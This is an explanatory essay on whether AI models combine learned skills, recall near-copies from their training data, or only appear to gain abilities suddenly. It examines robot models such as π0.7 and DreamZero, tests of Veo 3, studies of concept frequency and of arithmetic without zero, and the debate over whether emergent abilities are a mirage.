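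The researchers also investigated what makes the short tasks possible. They trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied fifth of the robot data, and another without a random fifth. Both versions had the same amount of data, but the one without the most varied fifth did much worse on new tasks. Variety itself therefore seems to matter, as the combination view predicts. However, the most varied fifth is also the most likely to contain something close to a test task, such as wiping a pair of headphones, so removing it may have taken away near-copies of the test tasks as well as skills the model could combine.

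### Folding shirts with unfamiliar arms

A new combination can also pair a familiar task with a different robot. Most of π0.7's laundry recordings came from two light arms fixed to a table. Ai and colleagues asked π0.7 to fold a T-shirt with two UR5e arms, which are longer and much heavier. They had recorded these arms doing other tasks, such as putting a pouch into a backpack, but never folding laundry.

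People steering the light arms often tilt the gripper to press the fabric against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 reached straight down instead, which suits those arms better. Repeating the recorded folding movements would not have produced this grasp. The model may have learned it from other tasks on the UR5e, though the paper does not trace where it came from. That would be a clear case of combination, with the sequence of folds coming from one robot and the way of moving from another.

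The team gave one point for each of three folds that came within 5 inches of the intended line, and up to three more for the quality of the result. An attempt succeeded only if it earned all six points. With subgoal images, π0.7 averaged 85.6% of the points and succeeded in 80% of its attempts. Ten experienced operators steering the same arms by remote control averaged 90.9% and succeeded in 80.6%. They had practised for an average of 375 hours across the company's robots but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e. Each made three attempts without warming up.

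These figures are less exact than they look. No number of successes out of 30 gives 80.6%, since 24 is 80.0% and 25 is 83.3%. The paper's text also doesn't state how many shirts the robot tried to fold. If it tried ten, eight successes would be compatible with a true success rate between about 44% and 97%.

The averages also suggest that when π0.7 failed, it went wrong earlier or more badly than the operators did. Every success earns full points, so an average score of 85.6% with an 80% success rate means that the robot's failed attempts averaged about 28% of the points. The same calculation gives about 53% for the operators.

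The company also tested its recent models on easier transfers. All of them could set a table on a robot that had no recordings of that task, when the recordings came from several other kinds of robot. When all the data for a task came from the UR5e and the test was on the smaller arms, the oldest model did badly. The gap between models was largest in putting shirts into a bag, where π0.7 clearly beat both earlier models. People had recorded this task with two small arms, using one to hold the bag open. The robot had only one large arm, and π0.7 used it to lift each shirt and drop it in.

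### Taking the goal from people and the movements from robots

Physical Intelligence had earlier tested whether a robot model could learn a task from videos of people. Human hands don't look or move like grippers, so researchers had usually edited the videos or altered the robot to narrow the difference. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) describes an attempt to use the videos without these changes. The team further trained π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, on a mixture of robot recordings and videos from cameras that people wore. They treated the human hand as one more type of robot and represented its movements as positions in space.

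In one of the four test scenarios, the robot recordings showed robots putting eggs into cartons in no particular order. Only the human videos showed eggs sorted by colour. To succeed, the robot had to learn the sorting rule from the human videos and how to handle eggs from the robot recordings. The other scenarios involved clearing a table, arranging spices and tidying a dresser. Adding the human videos roughly doubled average performance across the four scenarios.

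The team then varied how much robot data π0.5 was trained on before the human videos were added: none, a quarter, a half, three quarters, all of it, or all of it plus recordings from other types of robot. The human videos helped more when this earlier training was broader. In the egg task, robot data beyond about 60% of the full set stopped improving the model trained without human videos but kept improving the model trained with them.

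This comparison is more informative than the doubling itself because the human videos were the same every time. The additional benefit must therefore have come from the earlier robot training, which contained nothing about sorting eggs by colour. The company suggests that broad training leads the model to represent human hands and grippers similarly. In two-dimensional plots of the model's internal states, human and robot images form separate clusters after little or no pre-training and overlap after broad pre-training. Such plots can distort distances, and the overlap only correlates with performance, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

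The developers had collected examples of humans sorting eggs, so the task was not strictly untrained, although they had no examples of the robot doing it. The post also does not report the number of trials, so it is hard to judge how precise the factor of two is.

### Predicting a video before moving

A vision-language-action model can combine a known movement with knowledge from the web. For example, it may carry a can of cola to a picture of Taylor Swift even if her name appears in none of the robot recordings it was trained on. But Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) write in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* that such a model will typically fail to untie a shoelace if no recording shows that movement. They attribute this to the model being built on a network trained on still images and text, which show what things are but not how they move.

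Their alternative, Nvidia's DreamZero, starts from a video generator and has 14 billion parameters. It predicts the next stretch of video and the robot's movements together. If v is the future video, a the movements, c the instruction, and o what the robot has observed so far (including the position of its joints), the prediction breaks down into

π(v, a | o, c) = π(v | o, c) · π(a | o, v)

The instruction c appears only in the term for the video. The term for the movements covers only which movements would produce that video, and this relationship is the same for every task. The web videos used to train a video generator include people untying shoelaces. If DreamZero can generate a video of its own gripper doing so, it can in principle work out the movements from what it learned on other tasks. Subgoal images serve a similar purpose in π0.7, except that they show only the outcome and not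 the path to it. In practice DreamZero is a single network that learns both terms at once, so it need not keep them separate.

Ye and colleagues report that DreamZero's average task progress was more than double that of the best vision-language-action models in tests with new tasks and new environments. Task progress includes credit for unfinished tasks, so a doubled average doesn't necessarily mean that the robot completes twice as many tasks. Under Ai and colleagues' scoring, for instance, a robot that opens the air fryer, picks up the sweet potato and then stops has made 50% progress. The competing models differ from DreamZero in their starting network and training objective, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of predicting video.

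Two other comparisons are better controlled. With the hours of robot data held fixed, the team found that varied recordings led to better generalisation than many repetitions of the same tasks, which agrees with the findings on π0.7. They also gave DreamZero 12 minutes of video of people, or 20 minutes of another robot, demonstrating tasks missing from its own recordings. Performance on those tasks rose by more than 42% in relative terms, which would raise a score of 30% to about 43%. The videos contained no motor commands, so they could improve only the model's prediction of what should happen, and the movements had to come from what it had learned on its own robot.

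### Visual tasks from a video generator

Wiedemer and colleagues tested Veo 3, a video generator with no robot training, on 62 visual tasks. They generated 12 videos for each task and judged by eye how many solved it. Veo 3 sharpened a blurred photograph correctly in all 12 videos and traced the edges of objects in 11. It coloured in each object separately in only 4, and colourised a black-and-white picture in only 1. In another task, a person had to retrieve a walnut from an aquarium. The person used a tool in 11 videos, but the tool passed through the glass in 10 of them.

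Wiedemer and colleagues take any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability, and a rate near one as a sign that it is reliable. The standard for ability is generous, because a model meets it even if only one video in 12 is correct, as happened in a task where numbered bubbles had to pop in numerical order.

They properly measured seven of the tasks, and the table gives results for four. Each score is the best of ten attempts.

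| Task | What counts | Veo 3 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing edges | Agreement with edges that people drew (1 is perfect) | 0.77 | 0.90 for a specialised model |
| Outlining objects | Overlap with outlines that people drew (1 is perfect) | 0.74 | 0.73 for the image editor Nano Banana; higher for the specialised SAM 2 |
| Lining up one to nine animals | Right number of animals in the last frame | Up to 93% | About 69% for guessing |
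| Solving a 5×5 maze | Reaches the goal without crossing a wall | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |

Scoring the best of ten attempts overstates performance, because someone who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which attempt to keep. For edges and outlines, the score also comes from the best frame of the video. A random guess at the number of animals would be right one time in nine, so the chance of at least one correct guess in ten is 1 − (8/9)¹⁰, or about 69%. Veo 3's 93% is good but not remarkable by comparison. The edge score also understates Veo 3's performance in one respect, because the model traced real edges, such as those of leaves and tyre treads, that the human annotators had skipped.

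Specialised models outperformed Veo 3 in both tasks where the study compared them. Veo 3 also failed outright at some tasks, including estimating how far away each part of a scene is, tying a knot, and showing two robot arms folding a T-shirt. Wiedemer and colleagues regard all their scores as lower bounds, because a better prompt might raise them. They expect video models to replace most specialised vision systems once the video models are cheap and reliable enough. As evidence, they cite Veo 3's improvement over Veo 2, which Google had released only a few months earlier.

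### Where copying would give the wrong answer

These four lines of work all start with a broadly trained model and let people specify a new task in a form the model already handles, such as an instruction, a picture or a demonstration by someone else. In the robot experiments, the model also draws on one source for what should happen and another for how to move. In every case, the developers tested their own system.

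Most of the headline results can't show whether a model is combining skills or interpolating between training examples. A new model may beat an old one because it combines skills better, or because its larger dataset has fewer gaps between examples. The useful comparisons use tasks where following the nearest example leads to failure.

Ai and colleagues built two tests of this kind. In π0.7's training data, a robot clearing a table always puts rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. The team asked it to do the reverse, putting seven dishes and utensils in the bin and five pieces of rubbish in the tub. They also asked the robot to move a plate of food from the microwave to the fridge, though they had only collected recordings of food being moved from the fridge to the microwave. Copying the most similar recording would put every object in the wrong place. Earlier models struggled with both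 tasks, and π0.7 did much better. The generated subgoal images were critical in the fridge task, which suggests that the image generator contributed much of the new combination.

The reversals are both modest and convincing because every object, container and movement was familiar and only the pairing changed. The warehouse robot faces the same kind of problem if its training images link lying down with rest. It has to respond to this particular pairing of posture and place despite that association.

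In the egg experiment, the closest robot recordings show eggs being put into cartons regardless of colour, so a model that only followed them would not sort the eggs. The closest human videos show eggs being sorted by colour, but by people rather than a robot. DreamZero similarly improved by learning from video without motor commands. Both results indicate that a model can combine knowledge from two sources, but in each case one source showed the task itself.

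The best evidence from Veo 3 comes from a test of mirror symmetry. Wiedemer and colleagues drew a pattern on the left half of a grid and asked the model to reflect it on the right. Some patterns were familiar shapes, such as hearts and letters, which a model might complete from memory. Others were randomly coloured cells, which Veo 3 had almost certainly never seen. With the most successful wording, it got every cell right in 48% of first attempts for the familiar shapes and 68% for the random patterns. Memory of common shapes can't explain its success on the random patterns. Another wording gave 24% for familiar shapes and 8% for random patterns, and the worst gave only 4% for random patterns, so Veo 3 has the ability but prompts often fail to elicit it.

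A related test shows a limit on combining skills. Veo 3 saw an object before and after a change and had to apply the same change to a different object. It could do this for changes in colour or size, but when the object had been mirrored or turned, it scored below the 33% expected from guessing. It usually did mirror or turn the new object, but along the wrong axis, and taking a majority vote over ten attempts made the results worse. So Veo 3 can reflect a pattern when the instruction names the axis, but it can't reliably work out the axis from an example and then use it. Each step seems simple, but Veo 3 struggles to combine them. Similarly, π0.7 can load the air fryer only if a person names the steps.

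Nobody can be certain which tasks are new to π0.7, so Ai and colleagues acknowledge that the model may mostly be "remixing" skills that appear in its data under another label or as a by-product of other tasks. They argue that remixing is "the essence of compositional generalization", and that the practical consequences are much the same whether a behaviour is wholly new or combines old skills in a new way.

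That answer is fair for someone who only wants a sweet potato cooked, but less satisfactory for someone who has to predict failures. If the warehouse robot's alert comes from combining learned parts, it should fail if the model lacks one of them, such as knowing what a person looks like from directly above. If the alert depends on similar photographs in the training data, it could fail in any scene that differs enough from them, even when the model has learned every part.

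## The view that the ability was already in the training data

General-purpose models learn from so much data that even rare scenes can appear in it many times. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images. If only one in a million showed a person who had collapsed, the data would have about 400 such images, although nobody at OpenAI set out to collect them. Developers may therefore think a task is new to a model when the training data includes examples of it, and the model's success may surprise them only because they don't know what the data contains.

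Researchers who test language models call a related problem contamination. A test is contaminated when its questions, or very similar ones, appear in the training data, because a model can then score well by recalling answers. The Decoder points out that robotics now faces the same problem. A robot's training data might contain a recording of almost the same movements with a different object, which would make the robot's success look more inventive than it was.

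If this view is right, a model should do well on tasks that appear often in its training data, do badly on those that appear rarely, and fail on those that never appear. The combination view predicts much the same for the parts of a task, since a model can't combine skills it never learned, but it allows the model to succeed when the whole task is missing from the data. Evidence that exposure matters therefore doesn't settle the dispute unless it also shows whether the model needs exposure to the whole task or only to its parts.

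### Accuracy and the number of training images

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues counted how often 4,029 concepts appear in five public collections of captioned images. The concepts came from 27 standard tests and included objects, scenes such as an abbey, and actions such as brushing teeth. A captioned image counted as an appearance only if the caption contained every word of the concept's name and an image-tagging model also found the concept in the picture.

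The team compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. On average, performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count. For recognising images, this means

A(f) = a + b · log₁₀ f

where f is the number of training pairs that show the concept, A is the accuracy, and a and b depend on the model and the test. Each tenfold increase in f adds the same b percentage points.

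Web photographs almost certainly show far more people on their feet than people who have collapsed. The invented numbers below show what the formula would then imply, with a and b both set to 10.

| Concept | Training images (invented) | Accuracy | Extra images needed for 10 more points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person standing | 10,000,000 | 80% | 90,000,000 |
| A person lying down | 1,000,000 | 70% | 9,000,000 |
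| A person who has collapsed | 10,000 | 50% | 90,000 |

A model with these values would be much worse at recognising the people who need help than everyone else, but the gap would be fairly easy to close. Because the slope of the curve is proportional to 1/f, one more image of a collapsed person would raise accuracy on collapsed people 1,000 times as much as one more image of a standing person would raise accuracy on standing people. A developer who knew about the gap could collect the 90,000 images, though spotting collapsed people would then no longer be an untrained task.

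Models might also score well on common concepts because having more training images of a concept makes it likelier that some resemble the test images. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test data from a collection of 200 million. A model trained on the rest did substantially worse, but its accuracy still rose with the logarithm of a concept's count. The drop suggests that near-copies contribute a good deal to ordinary test scores, although losing a quarter of the data may explain some of the drop. The same relationship between count and accuracy appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial images and captions with a different mix of concepts.

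The researchers conclude that the success of such models "does not constitute 'zero-shot' generalization". They use "zero-shot" to mean handling concepts that are absent from the training data, which is stricter than working from an instruction alone. Their results show that CLIP's successes mostly involve concepts that appeared in its training data. However, most of the 4,029 concepts are what the combination view treats as parts. That view also predicts that a model will struggle with ocarinas if its training data contained hardly any. To test whether whole tasks need to appear in the training data too, someone would have to count combinations, such as a motionless person on a warehouse floor, and compare them with others whose parts are just as common.

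The relation also describes averages, so an individual concept can lie well above or below the line. The researchers grouped concepts of similar frequency, averaged each group, and dropped groups with very few concepts. Rare concepts may also be harder for reasons other than their rarity. The researchers built a test called Let It Wag! from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog and the wormsnake, and 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. But telling a wormsnake from other small snakes might be difficult even for a model trained on thousands of pictures of each.

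Among the larger models, each additional point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 additional points on Let It Wag!, so they seem to be catching up on rare concepts. The study covers CLIP models and image generators from 2024 or earlier, which are much weaker than the vision-language models a warehouse robot could use in 2026. Its exact scores are a poor guide to how those models would perform, but the imbalance in web data probably still affects them. More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in every collection, and the counts in one collection correlated strongly with those in another (0.63 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match), even though different teams had gathered and filtered them in different ways. Two models from different companies may therefore be weak on the same scenes, in which case using one to check the other would protect a warehouse less than its operators expected.

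### Searching for the air fryer

Physical Intelligence looked for similar gaps and near-copies in the training data for its robot model π0.7, to find out where the model had learned what an air fryer is. According to Ai and colleagues, the company found two recordings, after a lot of searching, of a robot closing an air fryer in a home. One was labelled "push the frying basket into the airfryer", and the other label described placing the basket at the far left of the counter.

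These labels show how easily a search can miss relevant recordings. Both spell "airfryer" as one word, so an exact search for "air fryer" would miss them. The second label doesn't mention closing anything, so a search for recordings of closing would miss it too. Labels also leave out anything the people who wrote them didn't think worth mentioning.

The search also found recordings from DROID, a public dataset, including the one in which a robot arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside. Ai and colleagues write that none of their models had "any action-level data of these particular tasks", meaning recordings of the robot's movements during the task. That is true of loading a sweet potato, but the DROID recording shows a different robot, in a different place, doing the broader task of putting an object into an air fryer. Whether the task was new therefore depends on how narrowly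 it is described.

Even so, recall of a near-copy doesn't explain the result very well. π0.7 had this recording in its training data but still couldn't finish the task from a general instruction and needed a person to name the steps. If it had been repeating what the DROID arm did, the coaching should have made less difference. The recordings may have taught it what an air fryer looks like and how the drawer moves, while its skill at gripping and placing things came from thousands of other tasks. The company thinks the knowledge came partly from robot recordings and partly from images and text on the web.

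The company replies that recombining familiar parts is what compositional generalisation means. This is reasonable, since a sentence can be original even if all its words are in the dictionary, but it is less convincing when the parts are larger. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a language model that can translate into French and can write JSON, a format for structured data, and so can produce a translation in JSON. Each skill is useful alone, and combining them adds something. In the air fryer case, the DROID recording already contains opening the drawer and putting something in, in the right order. π0.7 still had to combine this sequence with a new object, a new kitchen and a different robot.

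The reply also needs a result that would count against it, because any success can be called a new mixture of old parts. One test would be to remove the DROID recordings and the two home recordings, retrain the model, and repeat the coaching. If the robot still loaded the sweet potato, it would have built the behaviour from more general skills; otherwise, its earlier success would have depended heavily on the near-copies. Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of the robot data, which is a much coarser test because it takes away thousands of potential parts at once.

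The company's claim that the practical benefit is similar either way holds only if the model has learned the parts well, and the results on concept frequency suggest that models learn rare parts badly. A buyer who accepts the company's definition would still need to know which parts the training data covers. For the warehouse robot, it would be more useful to know how many people its training data included from above, in dim light or half hidden by a rack than whether the data included this exact scene.

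### Arithmetic without zero

The formula for concept frequency gives no prediction for a concept that never appears, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested that case by training small language models on arithmetic that left out the number zero.

Each problem added or subtracted two to four single-digit numbers, as in 4+9−8+8=13. The researchers generated 10,000 problems for training and kept back every problem in which 0 was one of the numbers or the whole answer, such as 2+6+0=8 or 3−3=0. 0 still appeared at the end of answers such as 10 and 20, and made up 2.5% of the symbols the models learned to produce. The models had therefore learned to write 0 but had never seen it used as a number by itself.

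The researchers also tested whether general knowledge of language would help. They trained one model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on web text before it learned any arithmetic. To keep mathematics out of that text, they turned most numerals into words and discarded documents that still contained symbols such as + or =, which left about 45% of the collection. They checked the filter by measuring how well the model predicted arithmetic problems. It did far worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

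None of the models learned to use zero. Over 50,000 training steps, their accuracy rose and levelled off on fresh problems without a zero but did not improve on problems with one. Two open models with about a billion parameters did no better. Their original training had included ordinary arithmetic, so the researchers replaced all the digits and signs with new symbols.

Small amounts of exposure then made a large difference. The model first trained on filtered text solved more than 60% of the test problems when 64 of the 10,000 training problems included a zero, and more than 90% when 1,024 did. Because the researchers varied the amount of exposure and kept the concept the same, this is better evidence of cause than a comparison between common and rare concepts in web data. Going from 64 to 1,024 is four doublings, so accuracy rose by an average of roughly 7 or 8 points per doubling, which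 is compatible with the logarithmic pattern in image models.

Only 64 of the 10,000 problems contained zero, but this makes learning look easier than it was. The models trained for 25,000 steps on 64 problems at a time, so they saw each problem about 160 times. Zero also appeared in 0.64% of the problems, which is probably a far larger share than collapsed people have in any collection of web images.

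Prior training on text also mattered. On average, the model that had it needed 48.5% fewer examples of zero to reach a given accuracy than an otherwise identical model without it. The text contained no sums, so the benefit came from something more general. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the model may have carried over an idea such as "nothing" from language, but they did not test this. The number of examples alone can't predict how well a model will do, because a model with broader training can learn more from each one.

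The team also left out each of the other digits in turn. The models did best when the missing digit was in the middle of the range and worst when it was 0 or 9. To find out whether 9 was hard because carrying begins after it, they repeated the experiment in base 8, which has the digits 0 to 7. This time 0 and 7 were the hardest. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the models interpolate from neighbouring digits, which a missing 5 has on both sides but a missing 0 has on only one. The models' internal vectors offer some initial support, since a missing middle digit had a vector similar to those of more digits than a missing 0 or 9 did.

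These results partly support the exposure view. Models that could add and subtract, and could write the symbol 0, still didn't work out what zero means from the pattern of the other numbers. The success with middle digits also looks more like filling a gap between known cases than like combining skills.

These results are less damaging to the combination view than they first appear, because the models lacked one of the parts they needed to combine. To solve 2+6+0, a model needs the value of zero, and nothing in the training problems gave it that value directly. A comparable robot would never have seen a person lying down. Real models have seen people lying on beds, beaches and sports fields, so they have the part and need to apply it in a new place. The models in this study are also tiny by current standards and had to answer without writing out intermediate steps, so their failure is not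 evidence that the largest models of 2026 would fail in the same way.

### A few hundred hours of children's video

Aw and colleagues trained a world model on nothing but unlabelled home video, and it can outline objects and judge distances. A model can therefore perform a task without worked examples of it in its training data. The training set was 868 hours of video recorded from the viewpoint of 34 young children, aged about five months to five years. That is roughly three months of waking life, and small enough for researchers to have a fair idea of what the recordings contain.

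After this training, the children's model correctly identified the farther of two points in a scene more than 90% of the time, which was better than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. The comparison favours the children's model because it received a left-eye and a right-eye image, and a system built specifically to use both views did even better. In tracking points between two frames of real video, the children's model was competitive with systems trained on labelled examples.

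The researchers then trained a version on only 132 hours from a single child. It performed about as well on most tasks, even when it was trained on each recording only once and in roughly the order the child had experienced them. A version trained on about 7,000 hours of more varied video was only modestly better than the one trained on 868 hours.

The network scored close to 100% in almost every category of a test of simple physics, such as what happens to an object when a hand moves the one beneath it. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the starting image was. The network therefore only had to do better than predicting that nothing would change. It was also given a few patches of the real outcome, which showed where the hand ended up.

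The children's recordings contained no outlines, distance rankings or answers to physics questions, so the network can't have memorised them. This rules out the narrow form of the exposure view, in which the data must contain the task together with its answer, but not a broader form. Objects move as a whole in almost every minute of the video, and nearby things shift more than distant ones whenever a child's head moves sideways. The network could have learned from thousands of examples of these regularities, although nobody had turned them into questions.

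This may also explain why the amount of video made so little difference. Moving objects are common in any child's life, so 132 hours of video already contain a great many of them. But a child could grow up without ever seeing an injured person on the floor, and many more hours of ordinary home video might not add a single example.

However, the hand-written procedures that get answers out of the network contain some of the knowledge of how to do each task. The network was trained only on frames a fraction of a second apart, and a person thought of giving it the views from two eyes to judge distance. The experiment shows that training can supply reusable parts without examples of the task, but not that the network can combine them by itself.

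### How to find out whether a task is new

A search of the training data can miss examples and can also count things that aren't examples. When Udandarao and colleagues searched for a concept of several words, their program accepted any caption that contained all the words, in any order. A search for "person lying floor" would match "a person standing on the floor beside a lying dog" and miss "marathon runner collapses at the finish", so they also checked the images. In 5% to 36% of the image-caption pairs, depending on the collection, they found no concept that appeared in both the image and the caption.

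Checking the images is only as reliable as the tagging model, which may be bad at recognising rare scenes. If it misses collapsed people, the search will find very few of them in the data, and this will look like evidence that the task was new. Outsiders also can't search data that a company keeps private.

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by training a new model on data that deliberately leaves something out, as Zeng and colleagues did with zero. Success or failure is then easier to interpret. But even Zeng and colleagues' careful filter left dates and times in the text, and turning numerals into words would have left the word "zero" in it. These leaks don't threaten the main result, because the models failed anyway, but if the models had succeeded, nobody could have been sure why.

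What the researchers leave out of the training data also matters. If a company removed every image of a person lying down and retrained its model, the new model might ignore the man on the warehouse floor only because it had never learned what a person lying down looks like. A better test would keep the images of people lying on beds and beaches and remove those of people lying on workplace floors, so that the model had seen each part of the scene but never the combination. But retraining a large model is very expensive, so most experiments of this kind use small models, which may generalise less well.

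An easier option is to invent a task that can't have been in the training data. For example, the random coloured patterns that Veo 3 had to mirror were almost certainly new. But an invented task may be new only on the surface. Mirror images are common in photographs and videos, so Veo 3's training data probably included many examples of reflection. Failure is also hard to interpret, because an invented task can be so strange that the model misunderstands the instruction. Once researchers publish the task, later models may train on it.

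New test images don't guarantee a new task either. Udandarao and colleagues downloaded the 130,000 images in Let It Wag! from the web, also the source of the models' training data, so some images may have been in both. Any overlap would make the models look better than they are, which means it doesn't undermine the finding that they do badly on rare concepts.

Changing a familiar task is often the most practical test, because the original version shows what the model would do if it were only copying. When Ai and colleagues asked π0.7 to move food from the microwave to the fridge, they knew the recordings they had collected only showed food moving from the fridge to the microwave. They wanted to see whether the model would follow the instruction, because a model trained on recordings that always show the same action in a scene will often ignore the instruction and repeat that action.

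Even a reversed task can be familiar from another source. The generated images of the next step, which were critical to π0.7's success in this test, came from a model trained on web data. The web contains plenty of pictures of people putting leftovers in the fridge, so the task was quite possibly not new to the system as a whole, even though the robot recordings didn't include it. To establish that a task is new, researchers have to check every source of training data, including the data behind any other model that the system uses.

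An operator could test the warehouse robot with four photographs of the same man in the same aisle, showing him standing, kneeling to read a label, lying under a truck with tools beside him, and lying still with nothing around him. A model that mainly links warehouses with people at work would tend to treat all four alike. A model that links anyone lying down with danger would also raise the alarm for the man under the truck. If the model raised the alarm only for the last photograph, neither association could explain it, but a few similar photographs in the training data still might. To rule that out, the developer would have to find those photographs, remove them and retrain the model.

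## The view that sudden abilities are products of measurement and prompting

Combining learned skills and exposure to similar examples can both explain where an ability comes from, but not why a model lacks an ability that a somewhat larger model of the same family has. Some researchers argue that the test or the prompt often hides gradual improvement in the smaller models. If they are right, developers could predict many abilities by measuring smaller models differently. This section uses "emergent" only in the sense that relates to scale.

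### The curves of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) plotted the test scores of five families of language models against the computation used to train them. On a test of short sums and multiplications, the scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models on the same test rose sharply at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while the largest models, with 70 to 280 billion, did clearly better.

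Wei and colleagues did not claim that an ability always appears at a particular model size. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, the collaborative test that included the emoji puzzle, a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM scored above chance, while the larger GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion) did not. Better training data may explain the difference. Their controversial claim was that the rise in scores can't be predicted from the scores of smaller models.

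"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" reported that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer was already falling among models whose scores were still close to chance. Critics of the paper later built on this finding. The paper noted that a test requiring an exact match can make gradual improvement look like a jump, but called this an incomplete explanation because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where an answer can't be partly correct.

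### How an exact-match test turns steady progress into a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this observation into a general argument. They start from the finding that a model family's loss on test data usually falls smoothly as the models grow. To illustrate, they assume that a model with N parameters has a loss per token of

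loss(N) = (N/c)^α

where c and α are constants and α is negative, so a larger model has a smaller loss. Since the loss is a negative logarithm, the probability of the correct token is

p(N) = exp(−loss(N))

An exact-match test awards a point only when every token of the answer is right. If the answer has L tokens, and an error in one token makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, the chance of a point is

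accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)^L

A test that counts wrong tokens instead would find, on average,

errors(N) ≈ L · (1 − p(N))

For an answer of ten tokens, the two ways of scoring give very different pictures of the same models.

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Wrong tokens out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
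| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |

Going from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five errors but adds only 11 points to the exact-match score, while going from 0.8 to 0.95 removes another one and a half and adds 49 points. A small test exaggerates the contrast. If the model in the first row answers 100 questions, there is a 91% chance that it gets none of them right and so appears unable to do the task at all.

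*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), cites an earlier study that tested models on three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If every answer had three tokens and errors were independent, the chance of getting a single token right would have been about 22%, 43% and 93%. For each tenfold increase in parameters, the share of fully correct answers rose by 21 points between the first two models and 64 between the last two, while the estimated accuracy per token rose by 64 points and then by only 44.

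Errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that forgets to carry a digit may get two digits wrong at once. When errors cluster, fully correct answers are usually more common than the formula predicts, so the real curve should be somewhat less steep.

Scores can jump on multiple-choice tests even though the answers are short. A model usually scores 1 if it gives its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. Suppose four models of increasing size label the photograph of the man in the warehouse "incident" or "normal", and give the correct label, "incident", probabilities of 0.30, 0.40, 0.49 and 0.51. Their scores are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the correct one, improves steadily with size. Lower is better, and it falls from 0.49 to 0.36, 0.26 and 0.24.

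This part of the argument is less complete than the part about exact matches. A published score is an average over many questions, so it jumps only if many of them cross the halfway mark at about the same model size, and the scoring rule doesn't explain why they would.

### Rescoring old results and creating new jumps

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Each model multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt. Under exact-match scoring, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. When the team scored the same answers by the number of token changes, additions or deletions needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model had an exact-match accuracy above chance.

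For model families it did not test directly, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" relied on published results. BIG-Bench has 39 preferred metrics, but the claimed emergent abilities appeared under only 4 of them, and more than 92% appeared under exact match or the usual multiple-choice score. The 92% figure would be weaker evidence that the metrics produce the jumps if most BIG-Bench tasks use one of those two metrics. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice scores jumped, its Brier scores did not. This comparison avoids the problem because it changes only the metric and keeps the model and task the same.

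The team also created jumps on purpose in vision models, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the photographs rebuilt with an error below a fixed cutoff, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that read handwritten digits showed the same effect when they had to get several digits right to earn a point.

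The vision experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump when the underlying performance has none, but they can't show that scoring created any particular jump in 2022. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The paper makes a narrower claim, that language models may have emergent abilities but some of those claimed so far appear to be mirages.

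Berti and colleagues object to several of the tests. If a model answers 4237 + 5487 with 2724 instead of 9724, the answer is one digit from correct but wrong by 7,000, so the smoother metric may give high scores to answers that merely look right. One graph that seems to show steady progress has a logarithmic axis, on which a rise from 10% to 100% looks no larger than a rise from 0.1% to 1%. They also consider the threshold for calling a BIG-Bench result emergent too strict. It required a suddenness score above 100, but four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would reach only 8.5.

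### Worked examples in the prompt

The curves of 2022 may also mislead because of how the researchers prompted the models. In the best-known tests, the prompt contained a few worked examples of the task. A larger model might do better because it is better at using examples in general, without having a separate ability for arithmetic or for answering questions in Persian.

Lu and colleagues tested this in 2023. By Berti and colleagues' account, they gave 22 tasks to models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) and separated the effects of worked examples, instruction tuning and prompts that ask for intermediate steps. Without worked examples, the models scored only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions tested knowledge of Hinduism, which a model can recall, and grammar with nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that the apparent emergence of reasoning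 depends on in-context learning, and that instruction tuning improves scores without adding genuine reasoning.

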